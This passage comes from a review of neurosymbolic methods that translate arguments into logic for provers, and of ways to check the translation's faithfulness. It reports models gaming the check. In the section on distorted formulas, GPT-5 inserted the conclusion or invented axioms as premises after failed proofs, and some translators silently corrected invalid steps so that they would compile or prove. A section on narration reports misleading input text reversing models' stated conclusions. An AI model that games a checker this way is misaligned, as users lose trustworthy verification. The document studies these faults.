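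Each step gets one of four states: no check needed, failed translation, proved, or translated but not proved. The prover found proofs for more than 80% of the theorems within a few attempts. Since a missing proof doesn't show that a step is wrong, Safe does not reject a solution for one failed step. Instead, a small neural network scores the whole sequence of states. Safe combines this score with one from another model, which predicts whether the steps will lead to the right answer, and uses the result to choose among five solutions.

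### Letting a model supply the truth values

None of these provers can detect a false premise. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) extend their 2025 method, in which a language model supplies the truth values of simple claims such as "Valium is addictive" and a logic program then reasons with those values.

For each claim, the model answers separately whether it can verify the claim and whether it can refute it. The claim counts as true if the model can only verify it, and false if the model can only refute it. If the model can do neither, there is a gap in its knowledge, and if it can do both, it contradicts itself. In first-order logic, every statement would follow from a single contradiction, so the program uses a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction about one thing, such as Valium, doesn't affect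 conclusions about anything else.

Allen and colleagues tested the method with a small collection of rules and facts about medicines, some of them deliberately false. From "Benzodiazepines are not addictive" and "Valium is a benzodiazepine", the program inferred that Valium is not addictive. GPT-4o refuted this, so the program recorded a conflict. It derived 712 statements and found 92 conflicts, including one for each of the 25 opioids that the rules implied were not addictive.

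The method depends on how well the model judges single claims. On two sets of 400 factual questions with proposed answers, asking separately whether each answer could be verified and whether it could be refuted raised macro F1 by about 6 points over asking simply whether the answer was true. But the higher score counts only the 50% to 59% of pairs on which the models gave a definite verdict. The models both verified and refuted about 30% of the answers. The simpler method had to judge every pair, so part of its lower score may come from hard cases that the other method skipped.

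Allen and colleagues prove that their logic remains sound and complete when a model supplies the truth values. The proof covers the reasoning from those values but doesn't show that the values are correct. If GPT-4o had wrongly treated opioids as non-addictive, it would have confirmed the false conclusions, and the program would have found no conflict.

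## What can go wrong when a model translates an argument into logic?

A proof can be correct even though its formulas misstate the argument, as happened when a model translated the premise about promises backwards. The same mistake is easy to make with "only". The argument "Only members may vote; Ann is a member; so Ann may vote" is invalid, because there may be other conditions for voting, such as having paid this year's fee. But if a model writes the first premise as ∀x (Member(x) → MayVote(x)), which means that every member may vote, the prover will prove the conclusion.

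### Kinds of translation error

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) sorts these errors into types. Its types for errors within a single sentence are based partly on an earlier analysis of about 604,000 wrong translations by students, so people make these mistakes too. The table gives an example of each main type. The last row comes from a checklist in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*.

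| Error | English | Faulty formula | What the formula means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong connective | Whoever makes a promise is bound | ∀x (Promised(x) ∧ Bound(x)) | Everyone made a promise and is bound |
| Wrong quantifier | Some promises are binding | ∀x (Promise(x) → Binding(x)) | All promises are binding |
| Wrong scope | If anyone objects, the vote is off | (∀x Objects(x)) → Off(vote) | If everyone objects, the vote is off |
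| Wrong direction | Ann comes only if Ben comes | Comes(ben) → Comes(ann) | If Ben comes, so does Ann |
| Wrong negation | Not every promise is binding | ∀x (Promise(x) → ¬Binding(x)) | No promise is binding |
| Wrong order | Ann owes Ben money | OwesMoney(ben, ann) | Ben owes Ann money |
| Dropped condition | Adults who make a promise are bound | ∀x (Promised(x) → Bound(x)) | Anyone who makes a promise is bound |
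| Lost "can" | Promises can be broken | ∀x (Promise(x) → Broken(x)) | All promises are broken |

Other errors concern the set of axioms as a whole. Take the earlier argument that Ann is bound because she made a promise.

- The model omits a premise. Without Promised(ann), the prover cannot prove Bound(ann).
- The model invents a premise, such as ∀x Promised(x), which means that everyone made a promise.
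- The model assumes the conclusion. It lists Bound(ann) as an axiom and then "proves" Bound(ann) from it.
- The model writes contradictory axioms, such as Promised(ann) and ¬Promised(ann). Anything then follows, including Bound(ann), which is why Faithful-Refiner tries to prove "False".

These errors can make a bad argument pass only when they make a premise stronger than the English or the conclusion weaker. For example, dropping the word "adults" from a premise makes the formula cover children as well, which can allow a proof that the original premise would not. Dropping "adults" from the conclusion gives the prover more to prove, because the conclusion must then hold for children too. Leaving out a whole premise can block a proof, as with the facts that LINC's translations lost, but it can never create one.

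Invented premises are a particular risk because a language model can draw on so much information that isn't in the text. *Know Your Limits* compares several ways of deciding what real contracts entail and reports that language models often relied on assumptions that were not in the contract. Methods that used an SMT solver were stricter and gave more cautious answers.

### How often do models distort the formulas?

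Kim and colleagues tested whether models distort the formulas to get Lean to accept a proof. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. For each problem, the model wrote axioms, a theorem and a proof in Lean. If Lean reported an error, the model could revise its work, with up to three attempts. The researchers ran each version of the experiment three times.

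In the one-pass versions, the model wrote the formulas and the proof together. In one of these versions, it was free to choose its answer. In the others, it had to try to prove the claim true in one run and false in another. If the premises are consistent, faithful formulas allow at most one of these proofs, so two successes suggest that the translation was distorted. One version also included a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

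Lean accepted between 87% and 99% of the one-pass files. Kim and colleagues found no systematic distortion. When the models could choose their answer, they answered "uncertain" in 27% to 43% of cases, and 94% to 98% of their "true" and "false" answers were right. When the models had to prove something that didn't follow, they usually reported failure.

On FOLIO, each model proved the same claim both true and false for 7 to 11 problems, depending on the version. Most of these problems were faulty. In one story, one premise is that James works in the lab and the next is that he does not, so even a faithful translation allows both proofs. After Kim and colleagues removed eight faulty problems, between zero and four cases remained.

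They also examined 124 wrong "true" or "false" answers from the one-pass versions. (The counts over all runs add up to 290, so the 124 probably exclude repeats.) Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged the formulas faithful in 95 of the 124 (77%).

The answer should be right if the formulas are faithful, Lean accepts the proof and the model reports what it proved. So in most of the 95 cases, either the problem was at fault or the judge missed a mistranslation. Kim and colleagues give examples of wrong official answers, contradictory premises, ambiguous questions and errors that the judge overlooked. The 77% figure is less reassuring than it looks because it doesn't separate these cases.

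In the other 29 cases, the judge found unfaithful formulas. The most common fault, in 11 cases, was added common-sense knowledge. Only two cases involved assuming the conclusion. The hint seems to have made unfaithful formulas more common, since the judge found them in 35% of the wrong answers from the version with the hint and 16% of those from the other two.

### Separating the translation from the proof

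Kim and colleagues also tested having the model finish the translation before starting the proof, which might keep it from adjusting the formulas to suit the proof. In the first stage, the model wrote the axioms and the theorem. In the second, it received them with an instruction not to change them and had to supply the proof.

GPT-5 added unstated axioms in 107 of 909 runs, or about 12%. Of the 105 additions the judge classified, 59 were the conclusion itself, 17 were common-sense facts, 13 had no basis in the premises or in common sense, and 12 produced a contradiction.

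GPT-5 seems to have added axioms in response to failed proofs. On 73 problems, it added axioms in some runs but not in others, and it averaged 2.1 attempts in the runs with added axioms and 1.3 in the runs without them. On FOLIO, 71% of its "true" and "false" answers were right, compared with 94% in one pass.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the formulas in the second stage, but it made errors in the first. One FOLIO problem has the premise "The United States won the most medals in Tokyo" and the conclusion that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. The argument needs another premise that connects medals won in a place with medals won at the games held there. GPT-5 translated the premise as a statement about a place and the conclusion as a statement about an event. It couldn't find a proof, so it added the conclusion as an axiom, although it then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1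 used the same formula for the premise and the conclusion, which made the proof trivial. It answered "true", which is the official answer, so the error didn't lower its score.

The translations also varied from run to run. "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" became a formula with ∃x in one run and ∀x in another. When the models worked in two stages, they gave the same answer in all three runs on only 61% to 72% of the problems, compared with 82% to 94% when they worked in one pass and chose the answer themselves.

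The 12% figure is probably specific to this set-up. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the second stage could not send a bad translation back to the first, which may have encouraged GPT-5 to add axioms. The second-stage prompt also included an example of a successful proof but none of a model giving up, while the ordinary one-pass prompt included both. Both models date from 2025.

The judge also made mistakes. Kim and colleagues checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and found that it had rejected some formulas logically equivalent to correct ones and had missed six subtle errors. They also checked only a sample of the right answers. Since a right answer can rest on unfaithful formulas, as DeepSeek-R1's did, the true number of bad translations could be higher than the study reports.

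### An invalid step has to stay invalid

People usually judge a translator on correct statements, but checking reasoning also requires it to translate incorrect ones faithfully. If the translator corrects a bad step, the prover will approve the corrected version and the reader will think the original was sound. For example, suppose an argument says "a is greater than b, and b is greater than c, so c is greater than a." A faithful translation must keep the wrong conclusion, that c is greater than a, so that the prover can refute it with a counterexample such as a = 3, b = 2 and c = 1.

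*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) calls this fault silent correction. The reverse fault is error induction, in which a valid step becomes a false formula. In one case, a translator dropped the condition that three numbers were the roots of a particular equation, which made the claim about them false. A third fault is semantic drift, in which a formula has the right truth value but the wrong content. An extreme example is a translator that writes 0 = 0 for every valid step and 0 = 1 for every invalid one.

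A prover can detect the first two faults without a correct translation to compare against. Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that experts had found free of errors. They had GPT-5.2 change each step slightly to make it invalid. Three models judged that 97.8% of these changes worked, and people who checked a sample mostly agreed with GPT-5.2's verdicts.

Each translator then translated both versions of every step, and a prover tried to prove each formula and its negation. A proof of the altered step showed that the translator had silently corrected it, and a refutation of the original step showed that the translator had introduced an error. The prover often couldn't settle a formula, and Cornish and colleagues didn't count those cases as errors. The test also can't detect semantic drift, so it gives only a lower limit on how often a translator is unfaithful.

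Cornish and colleagues tested four small models trained to write Lean statements and four large general-purpose models. All four specialised models often corrected invalid steps when translating them. Goedel was the best of the four at translating valid steps, but on the three harder sets of problems it also corrected invalid ones most often. The researchers think this is a side effect of training models to produce statements that have proofs.

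The general-purpose models made fewer silent corrections. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower overall failure rates than the best specialised model on every set. Part of this advantage may come from the prompt, which told the general-purpose models not to correct mistakes and included an example translation of a false sum.

The faulty translations include several of the errors described above:

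- Given the false step 2 × 54 = 118, StepFun wrote a formula with the correct answer, 108.
- Given the false claim that a line segment was 12 units long, GPT-5.2 wrote 12 = 12 and left out the line.
- Given the false claim that a customer's change is the amount paid plus the cost, Claude Opus 4.7 made this equation both an assumption and the conclusion.
- Given that 3ˣ = 5 and the false claim that 3ˣ⁺² = 51, Kimina made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption was impossible and the false claim followed from it.

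The same thing happens with people's mistakes. *LeanSide* (2026) presents a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged 2% of its translations of correct steps unfaithful (18 of 1,038), but 19% of its translations of incorrect steps (22 of 117), which are the steps where a student most needs the check.

In 12 cases, the cause was the system's own repair loop. For example, a student might leave out a transpose and so multiply two matrices whose sizes don't match, which Lean cannot compile. The system revised the statement until it compiled, and this removed the student's mistake even though the system had been instructed to keep mistakes. The student would have learned more from a failure to compile than from a success.

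### Why compilation is a weak test of translation

If a Lean file compiles, Lean can read it, its symbols are used consistently, and any finished proofs are correct. But a file can compile without proving anything. For example, in Kim and colleagues' one-pass prompt, the sample "uncertain" answer contains only axioms and a comment that neither the claim nor its negation can be proved.

A formula can also compile and mean something quite different from the English. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give the example of the theorem "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." For real numbers, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded. These are the central parts of two possible translations, where x and y are points in the set:

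- ∃x ∀y f(y) ≤ f(x)
- ∀y ∃x f(y) ≤ f(x)

The first formula is right because it means that at some point x the function is at least as large as it is at every point y. The second means only that for each y there is some x where the function is at least as large as it is at y, which is trivially true because x can be y itself. Both formulas compile, and the wrong one is much easier to prove.

A third translation compiles but omits the condition that the set is not empty, which makes the theorem false. The English sentence omits it too, so a literal translation would be wrong, but mathematicians know the condition is intended. A faithful translation therefore has to capture what the writer meant, which is harder to establish when the argument is about something less standardised than continuous functions. Mohammad and Sheikh report that even in graduate-level analysis, 19% of one leading translator's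 outputs changed the meaning.

Feedback from Lean can increase the share of translations that compile much more than the share that are faithful. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested this on 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models both judged it faithful. A version of GPT-5.2 with search tools and Lean's feedback produced translations that compiled for 87% of the statements, but acceptable ones for only 58%. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but were not accepted, and confirmed that 54 were wrong.

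Lean's feedback accounted for most of the gain in compilation, but nearly half of that gain came from translations that failed the test of meaning. An error message only identifies what stops the file from compiling. The model can fix the error by expressing the claim properly or by changing the claim, and Lean will accept either. The feedback still helped, since the rest of the gain came from translations that passed the test.

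*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* reports similar faults in larger projects by AI agents, including theorems with missing parts, extra assumptions or restricted parameter values. Lean had accepted all of these.

Newer models do much better on textbook statements. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge translations that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced without tools or feedback, and it accepted 83% of each model's translations. A review then classified only 4 of the 54 rejected translations as real errors, but Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so it partly assessed its own work. The statements also came from fields in which Lean's library already defines many of the main terms. Kim and colleagues point out that a model translating an ordinary argument has to make up its own predicates, with no library to limit its choices.

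### From the verdict back into English

After the prover finishes, the system still has to translate the result into words for the user. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) studies this last translation by itself. A solver can issue a certificate that lets another program confirm its result, but the certificate doesn't cover the sentence the user reads.

Researchers gave five small open models a solver's correct verdicts on computer-generated formulas and asked them to report what the verdicts meant. Under neutral conditions, only one model made any errors, in 4 cases out of 240. But when the material the models read also contained misleading text, they stated the opposite of the correct conclusion 61% of the time. A warning not to trust that material reduced this to 14%. In more than half of the reversed reports, the model repeated the solver's verdict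 correctly and then drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Huang and Deng did not test larger models, so these results may not hold for them. The problem still matters for checking arguments, because a model that reports the result may also have read the argument, and bad arguments are often misleading.

When readers need only a verdict, an ordinary program, rather than a model, can print the conclusion. Huang and Deng show that this removes the gap, provided that the formulas are faithful and the verdict determines the answer. But if readers want to know why an argument failed, a model usually has to write the explanation. In *LeanSide*, 4 of the 40 unfaithful cases involved an error in the translation back into prose, and in 3 of those 4 the formula was also wrong.

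A verdict of "true" suits a quiz question whose premises are given, but for an argument that someone wants to assess, it would be more accurate to print "the conclusion follows from these formulas" and list the formulas underneath.

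## How can the translation itself be checked?

As the puzzle about the golfers showed, a solver can accept a mistranslation without warning. For example, Z3 returns the same verdict for x > 5 as for x < 5, that the formula can be true. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair to make the point that no score based on the verdict alone can tell such formulas apart.

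Z3 could check the model's formula against a correct one by testing whether each entails the other. Nobody has a correct formula for a new argument, so every method has to compare the translation with something else. If the same model produces both, they may contain the same mistakes.

### Translating back and forth

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) have a model translate a sentence into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. Z3 then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. Both formulas must use the same fixed list of predicates, because Z3 treats Drives and Operates as unrelated predicates even when they mean the same thing.

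They tried this on 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law. With Claude Opus 4.6, the formulas agreed for 45% of the traffic rules and 62% of the hunting and fishing rules. With GPT-5.2, they agreed for 61% and 67%.

When the formulas disagree, a model looks for the first of the three translations that changed the meaning and explains what went wrong. The system redoes that translation and any later ones, for up to three rounds. With Claude, this raised agreement to 85% on the traffic rules and 86% on the wildlife rules. When the system instead started again from the original sentence each time, agreement was 65% and 82%. The difference on the wildlife rules disappeared when Amrollahi and colleagues repeated the experiment.

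GPT-5.2 was bad at finding the faulty stage. It picked the first translation in 83% of rounds on the traffic rules and 97% on the wildlife rules, largely because the prompt's instructions were to start there and stop at the first fault. When Claude did the diagnosis and GPT-5.2 did everything else, agreement reached 91% on the traffic rules and 95% on the wildlife rules.

These figures count agreements between two formulas, and both can be wrong. Here is how that happens if the first translation drops a word:

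- Original: Adults who make a promise are bound
- First formula: ∀x (Promised(x) → Bound(x))
- Back in English: Anyone who makes a promise is bound
- Second formula: ∀x (Promised(x) → Bound(x))

The two formulas are identical, so the translation passes, although neither formula was compared with the original sentence. If the second and third translations preserve the meaning exactly, the formulas will agree however bad the first one is. A disagreement therefore means that the second or third translation changed the meaning. It is only indirect evidence about the first formula, because a rule that is hard to translate once is probably hard to translate again.

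One of the researchers judged whether 25 of Claude's formulas were faithful, without seeing Z3's verdicts. The researcher found 13 of the 14 passing formulas faithful, but also 8 of the 11 failing ones, and the other four had only minor errors. So most of the failures were false alarms about the first formula, and the sample is too small to show that passing formulas are more often faithful.

Clark and Katz tested the same kind of round trip with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on correct ProofWriter formulas and on copies with one deliberate error. The check accepted 90% of the correct formulas but rejected only 22% of the altered ones, because the model usually carried the error into English and back.

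Comparing the original sentence with the English translated back from the formal version is more informative, since a reader would notice that "adults" is missing. Amrollahi and colleagues made this comparison with a small language model trained for natural-language inference. The model classified the two texts as contradictory or unrelated about twice as often for rules that had failed the equivalence test as for rules that had passed.

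The comparison can also show whether repair only made more wrong formulas agree. Across both models and both sets of rules, 258 rules passed before repair and 378 passed after each model diagnosed and repaired its own work. The published counts imply that the comparison flagged 15% of the passing rules both before and after repair. The newly passing rules therefore seem no worse than the others, although the model used for the comparison often misjudges legal wording.

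### Comparing several translations

Another approach is to translate the original sentence several times, use a solver to find which formulas are equivalent, and choose one from the largest group of equivalent formulas. A vote of this kind would treat x < 5 and x > 5 as different translations, whereas LINC votes on verdicts and could count both towards the same answer.

According to Amrollahi and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2024) combined such a vote with a measure of how closely each formula resembles the original when translated back into English. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) also relies on repeated translation.

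Each attempt starts from the original sentence, so a mistake in one doesn't pass to the next. But the attempts can still share a misreading, as LINC's ten translations can, and then the formulas will all be equivalent but wrong.

Using different models for the checks should make shared errors less likely. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system for research mathematics that runs four checks on each formula and divides them among different models. The system first removes the AI's comments from the Lean code, because they could bias the checks.

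A majority vote among different models can catch fewer errors than the best single model. Clark and Katz asked three small models from different families whether each ProofWriter formula matched its sentence. The best of them, Qwen, rejected 98% of the altered formulas and accepted 80% of the correct ones. The majority accepted 99% of the correct formulas but rejected only 61% of the altered ones, because the other two models accepted too many altered formulas.

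CLOVER, a system by Ryu and colleagues (2025), makes use of disagreement between translations. Clark and Katz report that a solver finds situations in which the candidate formulas differ, and a language model then decides between them. Take two candidates for "Only members may vote":

- ∀x (Member(x) → MayVote(x))
- ∀x (MayVote(x) → Member(x))

Suppose Ann is a member but is not allowed to vote. The first formula is false in this situation, and the second can be true. We then ask the model whether "Only members may vote" could be true in the same situation. It could, since Ann might not have paid her fee, so the first formula is wrong.

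This question is easier than asking which formula is faithful, and a person who can't read logic could answer it instead. The solver guarantees that the situation separates the formulas, but it provides no evidence about what the English means. If all the candidates make the same mistake, no such situation exists.

### Testing what a formula implies

*The Faithfulness Gap* proposes testing a formula by its logical consequences. A language model reads the original statement, writes test statements called probes, and predicts whether each one should follow. The system translates the probes into Lean and tries to prove the implications, spending at most 30 seconds on each. The pattern of results is the formula's "provability fingerprint".

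A translation of "Only members may vote" can be tested with two sentences. "If Ann is not a member, she may not vote" should follow from the formula, and "If Ann is a member, she may vote" should not. A formula that reverses the implication, so that it means "All members may vote", fails both tests.

The method also checks what implies the formula, because a formula that says too much still has all the right consequences. Suppose the formula for "Only members may vote" means "Only members may vote, and Ann is a member." That formula implies everything the original sentence does. But "Nobody may vote" implies the original sentence and not the formula, because it leaves open whether Ann is a member.

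Mohammad and Sheikh tested this on 2,183 mathematical statements paired with Lean translations, many of which they had altered by fixed rules, such as swapping two quantifiers or dropping a condition. The method detected 89.6% of the altered translations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. At the same rate of false alarms, a language model acting as judge detected 63.3%, and translating the Lean back into English detected 58.9%.

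This test favoured the method, because its probes target the same four kinds of error that the rules produced. But the method also did well on 384 translations written by a model. Its agreement with experts, corrected for chance, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 between the experts themselves and 0.58 for the model judge.

A more basic difficulty arises when the statements are theorems. Lean's library can prove both the theorem that a continuous function attains its maximum and the trivial version with the quantifiers swapped. A provable statement follows from anything, so within the library each version implies the other, and they are equivalent by the definition in *The Faithfulness Gap*. The method can tell them apart only because its prover often fails to prove a probe in 30 seconds without help from the formula. An ordinary premise, such as the one about voting, avoids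 this problem because logic alone neither proves nor refutes it.

Mohammad and Sheikh also describe a translation that the method wrongly accepted. The original statement was that a homomorphism between groups is injective if its kernel is trivial. In other words, a structure-preserving map between groups never sends two elements to the same place if it sends only the identity to the identity. The translation was about monoids, which are like groups except that their elements need not have inverses. This change makes the statement false, though Mohammad and Sheikh treat it as a difference of convention. For example, take the map that sends 0 to 0 and every other natural number to 1, where the operation is addition in the first monoid and taking the larger number in the second. Its kernel is trivial because only 0 goes to 0, but it isn't injective because 1 and 2 both go to 1.

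Lean provides independent evidence about which implications hold, but a language model predicts which ones *should* hold and writes the Lean versions of the probes. A model that misreads "only" could write probes that the reversed formula passes.

### Learning from correct formulas

Singh and colleagues trained a language model to recognise faithful translations. Their training problems came with reference formulas, so Z3 could label each translation as equivalent to the reference or not. They also made small changes to reference formulas, such as reversing an inequality, and kept those that changed the meaning but not the solver's verdict. Once trained, the model is given only the problem and the translation, and the score is its probability of answering "Yes".

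Each checking method was scored by how often it rated a faithful translation higher than an unfaithful one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 950 translations, the trained model scored 0.961 and a vote over five samples scored 0.863. On another set of 488, a version of the trained model scored 0.950 and a round trip through English scored only 0.578. Some of the 950 translations came from problems whose text was also in the training data, but leaving those out lowered the trained model's score only to 0.955.

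The independent evidence here is the collection of reference formulas, which cover problems other than the one being checked, so the model's score for a new sentence is still a prediction. Training also uses one reference formula as the standard for each problem, which is a mistake when a sentence has more than one correct translation.

### Two formulas for one sentence

"Every student read a book" has two readings:

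- ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Book(y) ∧ Read(x, y))), which means that each student read some book or other
- ∃y (Book(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Read(x, y))), which means that there is one book that every student read

Suppose the only students are Ann, who read only *Emma*, and Ben, who read only *Dracula*. The first formula is then true and the second is false, so they are not equivalent. The English sentence can have either meaning. Linguists call this scope ambiguity, because the readings differ in whether "every" falls within the scope of "a" or "a" falls within the scope of "every".

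An ambiguous sentence has no single correct translation, and such sentences are common even in test sets. A check that compares translations with one reference will therefore reject some good ones. A vote can also split between two correct formulas, and a round trip can fail because the model used one reading when translating and the other when translating back.

### How FOL-Proof uses a grammar

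FOL-Proof, by Clark and Katz, checks a translation against the English Resource Grammar, a large grammar that linguists built by hand. Without using a language model, it works out which formulas the grammar permits for a sentence and tests whether the AI-written formula is equivalent to any of them.

First, a parser finds the possible grammatical structures. "Every student saw a teacher with a telescope" has at least two, because either the students or the teacher may have the telescope. The parser leaves the order of the quantifiers open, so a second program lists the permitted orders. A third program, the adapter, turns each result into first-order logic by fixed rules.

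FOL-Proof then matches the predicate names. It treats Read and read as the same predicate but does not generally match synonyms, so a model that wrote Studied for "read" would fail. Finally, Z3 searches for a situation in which one of the two formulas, the model's or the permitted one, is true and the other is false. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent.

There are four verdicts. Three of them can be illustrated with "Every student read a book":

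| Model's formula | Verdict |
|---|---|
| ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Book(y) ∧ Read(x, y))) | Certified (first reading) |
| ∃y (Book(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Read(x, y))) | Certified (second reading) |
| ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Book(y) ∧ Read(y, x))) | Not derivable, because the book reads the student |
| Student(x) → ∃y (Book(y) ∧ Read(x, y)) | Invalid candidate, because no quantifier introduces x |

FOL-Proof's fourth verdict is "abstain", which it gives when the adapter has no rule for the sentence, when there are too many readings to examine or when Z3 can't decide. The standard adapter doesn't cover words such as "may" and "should", so FOL-Proof would normally abstain on "Every student should read a book".

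If the adapter can translate only some of the grammar's readings, FOL-Proof ignores the rest, so it could wrongly report "not derivable" for a formula that matches an ignored reading.

### How often FOL-Proof gives an answer

Clark and Katz used FOL-Proof to filter translations written by three small models before a reasoning program used them to answer questions. The program answered only if every premise and the question had a certified translation. The table compares this method with using the first translation that runs. RuleTaker is a test set of short rules and facts, much like ProofWriter.

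| | ProofWriter | RuleTaker | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered without the check | 89.8% | 96.5% | 51.9% |
| Right when answered | 85.2% | 88.4% | 98.6% |
| Answered with FOL-Proof | 25.5% | 70.2% | 56.7% |
| Right when answered | 100% | 100% | 100% |

FOL-Proof's selective accuracy, its accuracy on the questions it answered, was 100% on all three sets. But on ProofWriter it left three quarters of the questions unanswered, including many that it would have got right without the check. A single uncertified premise blocks a question. If each sentence had a 95% chance of being certified, independently of the others, all the sentences in a 20-sentence problem would be certified only 36% of the time.

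FOL-Proof also gave the right verdict on every formula in the test with deliberate errors, where the round trip did badly. But that test used correct formulas for only 4,297 of the 8,049 distinct ProofWriter sentences. When Clark and Katz gave FOL-Proof the correct formulas for all 8,049, it certified 78% and abstained on the rest.

The English is also very controlled. A typical ProofWriter rule is "If someone is luminous and they admire the otter then they are not placid." Clark and Katz made a harder test set, LongFaithCheck, with longer sentences. FOL-Proof judged all 2,000 of its formulas correctly, while the best model judge judged 74% correctly. But a program generated each sentence together with its formula, so these sentences also follow regular patterns.

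The adapter needs different settings for different test sets. For example, RuleTaker uses "the cat" as a name, while PrOntoQA uses "cat" as a category. Clark and Katz used a language model to help write these settings and tested them on some of the benchmark's cases. The settings are fixed rules that a person can inspect, but someone with a new kind of text would have to write new ones. Even then, the adapter would not handle words like "most", pronouns that refer to earlier sentences, many relative clauses or many statements about time, all of which are common in ordinary arguments.

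### Repairing rejected formulas

Clark and Katz also tested whether FOL-Proof's feedback helps a model correct its translation. They took 500 rejected formulas from LongFaithCheck and allowed three attempts at each. When the feedback was only that the formula had failed, the model produced a certified one in 4.8% of cases. A short diagnosis of the fault raised the success rate to 22.8%. Providing the permitted readings closest to the model's own formula raised it to 62.6%, and adding countermodels to those readings did not help.

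In the last condition, the model already has a correct answer and mostly needs to copy it. More generally, FOL-Proof can certify a formula only if it can derive an equivalent one itself. For the sentences it can certify, the model's translation therefore adds little beyond a choice between the readings, and the grammar can't check that choice.

### What the certificate assumes

A certificate is correct only if the sentence can have every reading that the grammar and the adapter produce. Some errors in Clark and Katz's tests show that they sometimes produce readings a sentence can't have.

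FOL-Proof certified 52 model-written translations that disagreed with the reference formulas, 10 in LongFaithCheck and 42 in PrOntoQA. Five were translations of sentences with the form "Some A R every B", such as "Some student read every book". Such sentences have two real readings, and the model had chosen the less obvious one. The other 47 are harder to defend. In PrOntoQA, FOL-Proof accepted "As are not B" as meaning that not every A is B, so "Promises are not threats" could mean only that some promises aren't threats. In LongFaithCheck, it accepted "Some A is not P" as meaning that no A is P, which would turn "Some promises are not binding" into "No promises are binding".

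Clark and Katz point out that the grammar generates these readings, and that accuracy would be 100% if the readings counted as genuine ambiguity. They acknowledge that speakers would not normally mean them. For someone checking an argument, the readings are errors. The one about binding promises is serious because it makes a premise much stronger than the original English.

A translation may capture a reading that the grammar permits but the writer didn't intend. FOL-Proof checks each sentence separately and accepts any permitted reading, so a model can use whichever one makes the proof work. One example is the earlier fallacy "Every event has a cause, so there is something that causes every event." The premise has the same structure as "Every student read a book", so the grammar should permit the reading on which a single thing causes every event. On that reading, the premise states the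 conclusion. Both translations would then receive certificates and the prover would accept the argument, although the writer probably meant only that each event has some cause.

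## How far can the test sets be trusted?

Most scores for these systems come from a few test sets, mainly PrOntoQA, ProofWriter and FOLIO. If the official answers contain errors, the scores are unreliable. Even if the answers are correct, a high score is weak evidence that a system can check real arguments if the test sentences are much easier to translate into formal logic than ordinary prose.

### Programs that write questions

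Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, created PrOntoQA with a program that works in four steps. It first generates a random chain of 3 to 10 categories, such as cats, carnivores and mammals, and gives some of them properties. Next, it places a named individual in one category and moves up the chain, one inference at a time, to make a proof. A simple grammar then turns the chain into English premises, and finally turns the proof into a question with its answer. Here is part of one item:

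- Each cat is a carnivore.
- Every carnivore is not herbivorous.
- All mammals are warm-blooded.
- Fae is a cat.
- True or false: Fae is not herbivorous.

The answer is "true", because Fae is a carnivore and so is not herbivorous. The sentence about mammals isn't needed. Every question needs only one kind of inference, from "all As are Bs" and "x is an A" to "x is a B". Some versions use invented words so that a model can't answer from what it already knows about cats. PrOntoQA-OOD adds other rules of deduction and proofs that combine them, according to *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025).

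Saparov and He kept PrOntoQA's grammar simple so that a program could turn a model's sentences back into logic and check each step. This makes PrOntoQA a poor test of translation, because a translator only has to reverse a few fixed patterns. Even these patterns can be ambiguous. "Every carnivore is not herbivorous" is meant to say that no carnivore is herbivorous, but it can also mean that not every carnivore is, which is the kind of reading that FOL-Proof wrongly accepted.

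ProofWriter also uses templates. *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Every A is B", in which a program replaces A and B with random words. ProofWriter has about 500,000 questions but uses only 101 distinct words and 48 sentence structures. FOLIO uses 4,351 words and 76 structures in fewer than 1,500 questions.

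Qi and colleagues also found that improvement on one test set doesn't always carry over to another. When they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on ProofWriter, its PrOntoQA score rose by 12 points but its FOLIO score fell by 14. Training it on FOLIO instead lowered its ProofWriter score by 14 points and its PrOntoQA score by 16.

AR-LSAT's puzzles come from a real exam, so their language isn't artificial. But examiners write each puzzle to have exactly one right answer, and few ordinary arguments are written that way.

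### What FOLIO's writers edited out

Students and researchers who had studied first-order logic spent 980 hours on FOLIO (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). They wrote 487 short stories, each a set of premises with one or more conclusions to judge, and gave every sentence a formula. They took ideas for 304 of the stories from random Wikipedia pages. For the other 183, Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues first generated a template by chaining valid syllogisms together, and the writers supplied the subject matter.

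One story, slightly shortened, is about turkeys:

- There are six types of wild turkey: Eastern, Osceola, Gould's, Merriam's, Rio Grande and Ocellated.
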